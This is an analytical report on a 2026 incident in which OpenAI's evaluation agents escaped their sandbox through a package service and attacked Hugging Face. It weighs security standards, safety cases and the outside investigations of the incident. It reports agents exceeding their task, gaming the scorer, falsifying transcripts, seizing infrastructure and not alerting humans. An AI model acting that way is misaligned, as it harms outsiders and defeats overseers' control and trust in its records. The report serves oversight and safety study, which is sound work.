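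Anthropic also said in August that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level, which is probably true. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL-2 and moving towards SL-3, though she added that nobody states this publicly. But this is a weak defence, because competitors being equally exposed does not reduce the company's own risk of theft.

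A rating of SL-3 is also less exact than it sounds. RAND describes its lists of controls as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed about what SL-3 should include. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether a company meets SL-3.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

RAND studied only the theft of weights. A thief has to get in and then copy the weights out, and RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes the copying easier to notice or prevent. One of the SL-4 controls, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, could make theft impractical but still let through the few kilobytes of commands that an agent needs to attack another company.

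An agent under test starts inside the company's systems, with a command line that the company gave it. OpenAI's agents did not need the company's weights to harm Hugging Face, so a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still fail to protect outsiders. A well-sealed test environment also does not stop an employee from copying the weights from somewhere else.

OpenAI's history shows how a rule against theft can fail to stop AI agents from getting out. Wilkins reported in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that in 2025 the company tightened security against spies and adopted a "deny-by-default" policy, which required approval for outside connections. Babel's *FT* tied the policy specifically to protecting model weights. A year later, the agents' containers had no direct internet connection, which is consistent with such a policy,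 but the agents could still get out through the package service, Artifactory.

Expertise in one problem doesn't guarantee success with the other. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report. Irregular later supplied the test environments that were open to the internet by mistake.

Much of RAND's advice still applies. At SL-3, defenders must assume that an attacker has unexpected access or knows unpublished flaws, and both were true of the July agents. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that finding a particular bug is a detail once there is enough exposed software to search. SL-3 would be a reasonable starting point for containment if a company applied it to everything a model can access. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic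 Insights* has since extended the scale to the ideas behind models, which it also treats as things an adversary might obtain.

### General security standards and what an audit checks

The Cybersecurity Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists outcomes, such as knowing what systems the organisation has and limiting who can use them, but lets each organisation decide how fully to achieve them. RAND warned that organisations using such flexible frameworks can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires. These differences matter more when a company's failures can hurt others than when it risks only its own money.

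The April 2025 revision of SP 800-61, NIST's guidance on incident response, follows the same six functions. An organisation should define in advance what counts as an incident and escalate incidents when necessary. It should then work out the extent and cause of the damage, and check restored systems before returning them to normal use. It should apply lessons to its defences as soon as staff learn them, without waiting for a final review.

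OpenAI's response of July 5 to 7 looks weak against that guidance. The leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board, so they had not established how far the problem extended. OpenAI's technical report also describes no test of the rebuilt service before the cyber evaluations resumed.

NIST does not certify companies against either document. Companies that want a certificate or an audit report usually use ISO 27001 or SOC 2. ISO 27001, an international standard, requires a company to run a security management system, which includes assessing its risks, choosing controls, justifying the ones it leaves out, and correcting the faults it finds. An outside body certifies the system for three years and makes shorter checks during that time. SOC 2 is an audit by an accounting firm, based on criteria from the profession's American body.

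A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a company requires someone to examine every serious alert within half an hour. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would read the rule and confirm that the alert system can page someone. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would also check records of past alerts to see what staff did and when.

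Checking how procedures operate in practice is much more informative, but auditors usually test samples. If a company had 250 serious alerts in a year and mishandled one, an auditor who picked 25 at random would have a 1 in 10 chance of seeing it. Sampling is good enough to find a rule that staff routinely ignore, but it is likely to miss a single bad decision that leads to a break-in.

An audit of this kind mainly tests whether a company did what it said it would do, so even an auditor who chose to examine OpenAI's June 27 alert might have passed it. Staff had investigated the alert, and no rule yet required them to stop the run.

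A company can also limit an audit to the products it sells to businesses and leave out its research network, where the Hugging Face incident began. A customer who sees a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 logo should find out which systems the auditors examined.

OpenAI has tested its new monitoring itself. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it replayed the recorded July activity through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had not explained how it knew the monitoring would have worked. The interval suggests that OpenAI is counting from a takeover of a sandbox's virtual machine on July 9, but agents had been on the public internet since July 8.

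The September 20 escape was a harder test because it happened during real training and used a different gap, a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The response to this escape is better evidence than the replay, but it is one event and the figures come from the company. An auditor would want to see every alert from several months, including those staff dismissed.

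### What safety engineers do differently

Security standards mostly list controls or outcomes for a company to meet, whereas safety engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, likened the break-in to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

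In a hazard analysis, engineers list the dangerous conditions a system could get into, look for everything that could cause them, and decide how to prevent each cause or limit its effects. They look especially hard for causes that defeat several protections at once. In 1989, for example, part of the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up in flight, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The aircraft had three systems so that it could survive losing one or two, but their lines ran close together in the tail.

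A safety management system covers how the organisation around a machine manages safety. In aviation, this includes naming who is accountable for safety, getting staff to report hazards and near misses, assessing the risk of changes, and checking that controls still work. Under this system, the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May would have filed a report even though nobody had been hurt. Someone responsible for safety would then have had to record what the company did about it. That step was missing, and a better sandbox could not have replaced it.

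A safety case is a single argument made up of a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. Most importantly, the burden of proof is on the system's operator, who has to show that it is safe enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI before the 2026 incidents. It proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. This matters for tests like ExploitGym, which take place long before a customer sees the model.

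OpenAI adopted the idea of safety cases for AI training on September 28, 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each increase in capability.

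The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines:

- Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment.
- Use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes and every service that a model could touch, then close the gaps.
- Store transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
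- Monitor runs live, with an alert that pages someone and automatically pauses the run.

They apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment inside or outside the company.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had criticised OpenAI's August report, thought full adoption would be a great improvement. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he noted that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, but he wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to be able to veto it too. He also wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the controls stopped it. By that rule, the connection that OpenAI's network controls blocked on July 9 would have counted as an incident.

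He doubted that all the measures together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. More generally, a safety case needs an argument as well as a list of good practices. It has to explain why the practices are enough for the particular model and what evidence would show that they aren't.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear which ones the group sees. The larger weakness is that the people OpenAI names as approving or overseeing a case are its own managers and directors. In the British nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case, but a government regulator examines it and can refuse permission.

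### The companies' own frameworks

AI companies' frameworks are the only candidate standards that deal directly with what models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared all included tests of a model's full capabilities, conditions for halting development, and an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) shows that the companies differ in who decides. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, while Google relies on internal councils.

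These frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which fit the July failure badly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) made cybersecurity a "tracked" category, with defined thresholds and required safeguards. "Undermining safeguards" and "long-range autonomy" were only research categories, with no thresholds and with tests still in development. The break-in involved all three, since the agents had the skill to hack, kept at it for days, and used that skill against their own containment.

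OpenAI changed its rules several times in 2026. In May, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it says applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and on NIST's guidance for AI risk. OpenAI says the framework can also cover models used only inside the company when the risk comes from getting around oversight. OpenAI had therefore recognised, at least in writing, something close to the July problem about six weeks before the break-in.

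In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company presented the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards and not only as a response to Hugging Face. The safety-case guidelines and stage-by-stage reviews followed in the autumn. These revisions were mostly stricter, but a company that sets its own standard can also loosen it. Compliance with such a standard is fairly good evidence that the company keeps its commitments, but weak evidence that those commitments are sufficient.

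A shared standard would help with that. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists planned tasks including setting norms for reporting incidents, specifying how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accrediting independent auditors.

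Meta, a major competitor, is unlikely to join willingly. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA's powers are also unsettled. A RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care identified four foundations of a system that companies obey: capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. SAFA's planned tasks would provide requirements and some of the checks, but it is unclear what would happen to a member that failed them.

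### What each standard would have required of the package service

The table shows how much the choice of standard matters by applying each one to Artifactory's outside connection, shared credential and unknown flaws.

| Standard | What it would have required | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| RAND levels | Minimal permissions from SL-1; little exposed software and two independent layers by SL-3; a strict list of permitted software, especially in sandboxes, at SL-4 | Whether any of this applies to a service that gives no route to the weights |
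| NIST framework and SP 800-61 | Minimal permissions and monitoring; after July 5, a search for the cause and extent, and a check of the rebuilt service | Whether such a service belongs in a hacking test at all |
| ISO 27001 | A risk assessment and a reasoned choice of controls, if the research network was in scope | How much risk is acceptable |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Proof that the controls OpenAI had described worked during the audit period | Whether better controls were necessary |
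| Hazard analysis | An answer to what happens if an agent takes over the service | How likely a takeover is |
| Safety case | Evidence that agents could not use the service to reach outsiders | Whether anyone independent would test the evidence |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical | How tightly to secure a service that models use during tests |

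The shared credential would have been hard to justify under most of these standards, but they might not have ruled out the outside connection. A security team following a list of controls could have given Artifactory strong passwords, prompt updates and good logs, and a single unknown flaw could still have let the agents reach the internet.

A hazard analysis would have been more likely to catch this:

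1. Name the harm: an agent attacks a company that has nothing to do with the test.
2. Name the condition that makes it possible: the agent can send traffic to the internet.
3. List the routes, including the direct connection, the relay for web pages, and the package service.
4. For each route, assume that the agent has taken control of whatever stands in the way, and see what is left to stop it.
5. Where nothing is left, add an independent barrier or close the route.

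OpenAI had closed the direct connection. For the package service, the answer at the fourth step was apparently that nothing reliable remained. The analysis doesn't require knowing about the zero-day, because it assumes that something will break. It leads naturally to a store of packages with no outside connection, much as OpenAI's critics proposed in July. But it depends on the people doing it, because engineers who trust a commercial product may never ask what happens when an agent controls it.

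A safety case would have mattered most at the July 7 restart. Suppose OpenAI had approved ExploitGym on the claim that agents could not reach outside systems through Artifactory. The July 5 discoveries disproved that claim, so the approval should have lapsed. To restart, someone would have had to explain in writing, with evidence, why a rebuilt copy of the same product would withstand the same kind of agents, which would have been hard to do honestly in two days.

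OpenAI's September guidelines now address this case almost directly. They recommend attacking every service a model could interact with during training. Their example, quoted in The Indian Express, is an internet cache, which, like Artifactory, sits between the models and the internet.

### Does stricter isolation slow research too much?

The usual objection to such standards is the cost. OpenAI said in August that meeting its higher security requirements had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments. Isolation can also delay safety research, which runs on the same systems, although OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first.

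People who want better security acknowledge its drawbacks. Rosen, now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that stronger protection would slow the improvement of models and have a real economic cost, according to 世界新聞網's Chinese-language report *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial measures at SL-4 and SL-5 were those expected to reduce productivity and collaboration the most. Another worry is that a company that isolates its models carefully may fall behind competitors that don't.

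Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the objection wrongly starts from the laboratories' assumption that their training must happen and that they should then try to minimize incidents. He argues that they should train only if they can guarantee that they won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is their problem. His argument is persuasive in Hugging Face's case, because the company bore the damage and gained nothing from the test.

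But an absolute guarantee is probably too much to demand. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay and the company did pay, but not if the possible damage has no limit. That rule seems more workable, but it requires someone to estimate the worst case beforehand, and OpenAI's staff did not foresee it in June even though they could see the agents' activity.

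The burden of isolation also depends heavily on what a company isolates. Office work and ordinary coding may need the internet, while a fixed set of hacking exercises can run on software saved in advance. RAND made a similar point about model weights, arguing that better-designed interfaces can let many people work with a model without letting them copy it.

OpenAI's later conduct weakens the objection further. In November it wrote that the responsible approach at present was to train frontier models with no live internet access, and it accepted that its new requirements slowed releases. The change was certainly expensive, because OpenAI had to rebuild much of its research system. But it had also lost research time because of weak isolation, including two weeks of paused training in August and 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI has not published figures for comparing those losses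 with the cost of building the stricter system before the July tests.

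## What did the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident examine, and what could they not judge?

Outsiders can't measure OpenAI's procedures against any standard without records that only OpenAI holds. The company showed some of these records to two groups. Three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved and published a 91-page report. The security firm CrowdStrike checked parts of OpenAI's investigation, but its conclusions don't appear to be public. Neither group has published a judgement on whether OpenAI controlled its models adequately.

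### The terms of the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work at its offices that evening. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.

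Under the agreement, the investigators were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which was sensible because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. None of the questions was about OpenAI's staff or its security.

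The investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to New York Times reporting in The Indian Express. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set of data. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

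### How two days became six

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and part of the agents' message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

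On August 3 the outside investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for fuller data, but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling everything would have taken much longer, and invited them back on August 5 and 6 to work with the data they had. To measure how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board during that visit. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

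OpenAI then brought the investigators back for August 15 and 16 and gave them 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They estimated that well over 95% of messages had their authors covered by the transcripts. This is reasonable, because if the figure were only 95%, a sample of 100 would have one miss or none only about 1 time in 27. Because many transcripts have gaps, the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

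Both the search and the sample depended on the main message board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both. The investigators found agents exchanging information elsewhere, but thought these exchanges were a small part of the total.

If the investigation had ended after two days, the public account would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity. Cotra told the Times that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but the episode shows how much a company's first selection of data can shape an outside report, even if the company hides nothing on purpose.

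### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators also explained the attack differently from OpenAI, which had said in July that its models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents could already produce the answer to any task. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still described the agents as looking for solutions online, although the accompanying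 post also included the scorer explanation.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues described some of these instructions, which told each agent to use one specified flaw in its target and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

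Some of these findings help outsiders judge OpenAI's control, although the investigators did not use them that way. Agents could leave messages in Artifactory, the package service, using only the permission they needed to install software. Removing the shared credential in early July therefore could not have prevented the second message board.

OpenAI also launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, while earlier ones were already looking for a way into Hugging Face. Many of the new agents found the board and joined in. This is strong evidence that nobody at OpenAI was following the test closely, because the company would probably not have launched more agents if it had known what the earlier ones were doing.

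Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack then faded. The investigators don't know why. OpenAI's event table shows no response by staff that day, so the runs may have reached a limit. If so, the attack weakened partly by luck. OpenAI's job records could presumably show why the agents stopped.

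### What lay outside the scope

The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, OpenAI's investigation, and its planned repairs. It also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The agreement left out three questions from a proposal for deeper investigations that METR had published the day before: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it.

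The period under investigation formally began on June 26, but virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, and both Forlini and a summary by Greenblatt (2026) describe the period as July 7 to 13. The formal period included the June 27 alert and the July 7 restart, which involved two of the most important decisions by OpenAI's staff. But the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff had let the test continue after the alert or who had approved the restart, so their report reveals little about how staff handled alerts in that period.

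For that reason, the review is good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about the company. OpenAI did not hide this. It called the work an assessment of "model behavior" in July and an investigation of "model alignment issues" in August.

The investigation had not tested any security controls, but news coverage made it easier to read the report as a verdict on security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers as saying that better controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and they may well be right. Cotra gave her broader opinion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she subtitled a "major warning shot". She said these views were not METR's.

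The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. This left at least one apparent conflict unresolved. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, but the investigators believed they had the real transcripts, the kind a scoring model would have used. The conflict matters because OpenAI's new monitoring depends on records that agents can't alter.

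### Using AI to read the logs

Nobody could have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens each, they would contain close to a billion words in total, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or helping other agents. For each passage it flagged, Sol wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the final results from three of the twelve searches.

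The investigators had serious doubts about this method. Sol overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, which later work found in at least 96 transcripts. They expect that other errors remain.

Sol also tended to accept the agents' view of what they were doing. In one case an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive, but Sol's summary didn't make this clear. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action. Wijk told the Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous". Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", and said the AI systems were somewhat sloppy because none of them could read all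 the data.

Because Sol had taken part in the attack, the investigators also could not rule out that it lied about other agents' conduct, although they found no sign that it had. A shared blind spot seems more likely to me than a deliberate lie. A model that regards some kind of misconduct as reasonable may both commit it and fail to report it, which would have the same effect as lying.

Repeating the most important searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check. The logs could have stayed in OpenAI's offices, because an open model can run on the company's own machines. Hugging Face had already used open models to reconstruct the attack from its side.

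These doubts affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes largely from counting entries on the board, and the number of agents from a plain text search, so both are fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's classification and could be far off. Claims that something did not happen are the weakest, because they depend on Sol having missed nothing. One such claim is that no agent alerted a human, although this is consistent with OpenAI learning of the attack in other ways.

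### Redactions and working relations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation, which it had agreed from the outset to let the investigators describe. When it removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers so. The investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts they had marked.

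That statement is a valuable safeguard because it comes from people who saw the full text and are vouching for the cuts. But some of the marked cuts were substantial. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model, which could have helped readers understand the model's behavior. Its usual reason for making cuts was to protect intellectual property.

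OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They explained in a footnote that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

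They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages the pressure affected. It probably softened the wording more than it changed any number. The pressure would be harder to resist in a review of the company's own decisions, where the main findings would be about people rather than software. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs companies to invite it back.

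### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, criticised the review's scope even though his chief scientist was one of the investigators. He told the Times that it covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably matters more for understanding how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the causes.

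He has a good case, because an agent with administrator powers inside the company that is supposed to contain it could do more lasting harm than one that has broken into somebody else's servers. But another week of transcripts would not have been enough if the investigators could still ask only about the agents. They would have learned how the takeover happened without being able to judge why OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs.

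Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, disputed that AI companies need special secrecy. She said outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Her comparison weakens the case for some of OpenAI's restrictions, particularly those on material that investigators could have examined in confidence.

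A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American air crashes.

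OpenAI replied to the Times that it had invited the investigators and supported the publication of their report. It said the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and promised to use what it had learned to support future investigations better. The investigators also called the exercise an excellent precedent. While OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation, they had received more than a thousand transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted.

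The investigation is a good precedent for access to agents' records but a poor one for judging a company, because OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions and controlled what the investigators could publish. It also falls short of what Hugging Face had requested. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, its CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI in July to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. OpenAI has since published a good deal, but other researchers still can't check the investigators' work against the full logs.

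### What CrowdStrike did

OpenAI mentioned unnamed external advisers on July 25 and named CrowdStrike four days later. It said the firm had been helping since early in the response to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models did in its own network and Hugging Face's, and how others were affected. The technical report adds that the advisers helped identify changes to technology, policies and procedures.

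CrowdStrike's work may therefore have addressed the question of control more directly than METR's did. It covered OpenAI's own network and could have included the repairs. But OpenAI has apparently not said which findings the firm checked, which records it saw, or whether it disagreed with anything. "Validate" could mean repeating the forensic analysis from the original logs or reviewing a summary by OpenAI's staff. CrowdStrike does not seem to have published its own report, so its involvement shows only that an experienced outsider looked at some of the evidence.

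CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, which may help explain the silence. In the United States, a company that hires experts through its lawyers can sometimes keep their work confidential in later court cases. Companies commonly hire experts this way after a security breach, but OpenAI has not said whether confidentiality was its reason. The arrangement may encourage experts to be frank with the client, but it gives the public little information.

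CrowdStrike also does business with OpenAI. In April, CrowdStrike (2026) had launched Project QuiltWorks, a coalition for finding and fixing software flaws that included OpenAI and used its models. On September 2, a week after the technical report came out, CrowdStrike announced an expanded partnership to protect OpenAI's coding agents and bring an OpenAI model to CrowdStrike's platform. None of this shows that the firm went easy on OpenAI, and a forensic company has a reputation to protect. But METR published its terms and possible conflicts of interest, which lets readers take them into account, and CrowdStrike has published nothing comparable.

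### Who judged what

Two other companies examined parts of the incident. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, with support from outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach. Hugging Face's evidence is especially useful because OpenAI did not control it, but it shows little of what OpenAI's staff knew or did. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches. JFrog's work is an outside check on one part of the repairs, but it doesn't cover how OpenAI uses Artifactory.

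OpenAI's board committee on safety and security oversaw the company's review and received regular briefings. It could have asked about the June and July decisions, but it is part of OpenAI, and the company's published accounts of the incident include no findings by the committee.

The table compares these reviewers on the four tests of adequate control and includes OpenAI's account for reference. It leaves out a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring. Outside commentators made the clearest judgements on design and response, but they relied heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose.

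| Reviewer | Was the design fit for the known threat? | Did the controls work as designed? | Did anyone stop the failure in time? | Did the company correct the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | Outside the scope | Showed what agents got past, but did not assess the controls | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| CrowdStrike | No public conclusion | Checked OpenAI's account of the models' actions; no public conclusion | No public conclusion | May have advised on changes; no public conclusion |
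| Hugging Face and its forensic specialists | Not examined | Documented the attack on its own systems | Showed when the attack reached Hugging Face | Repaired its own systems only |
| JFrog | Not examined | Reproduced the flaws in Artifactory | Not examined | Helped validate the patches |
| Commentators using public documents | Mostly no, because the package service had an outside connection | Could not check | No, judging by OpenAI's own dates | Could assess only the published plans |
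| OpenAI itself | Says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat | Says unknown flaws defeated the sandbox, and that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests | Admits that early signals should have led to an earlier response | Lists repairs and reports its own tests of them |

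## Do embedded evaluators give a better view?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had to ask OpenAI's staff for each set of data, and found out only later how much they had missed. An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with continuing access to some of its systems and people, so it is more likely to know what to ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let such evaluators in. Both have since done so, but on very different terms, and by early December one of OpenAI's assessors had publicly complained about how little it could examine.

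### Why work from the inside?

Outside testers used to see mostly finished models. In June, for example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that later attacked Hugging Face. METR queried the model through OpenAI's API, read its raw reasoning, and received written answers to a questionnaire. METR was bound by a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. This kind of access could not have revealed that agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test took over the package service, Artifactory, on June 26, the day the evaluation came out.

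Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argued for closer access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious harm during internal use, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model, such as how staff respond to a worrying sign and whether monitoring covers every use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

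Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it was arguing for work it hoped to do. But the Hugging Face incident supports its case. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and testing a finished model could not have revealed that in June the on-call staff advised against stopping the test.

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In an open letter the same month, more than 100 experts said they lacked the means to verify AI safety. Embedding gives some of those means to a few people the companies accept, and everyone else has to rely on what those people are free to publish.

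### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI had already tried the idea when Altman made his promise. From July 21, the day it admitted its models' part in the attack, until August 11, it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its system for monitoring models. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and employees accompanied them on site.

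The reviewers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Its statement did not cover any weaknesses outside production.

This is the best evidence so far that deep access helps. In three weeks, two people found faults that OpenAI's staff had apparently missed, and they would have been much less likely to find them without the source code.

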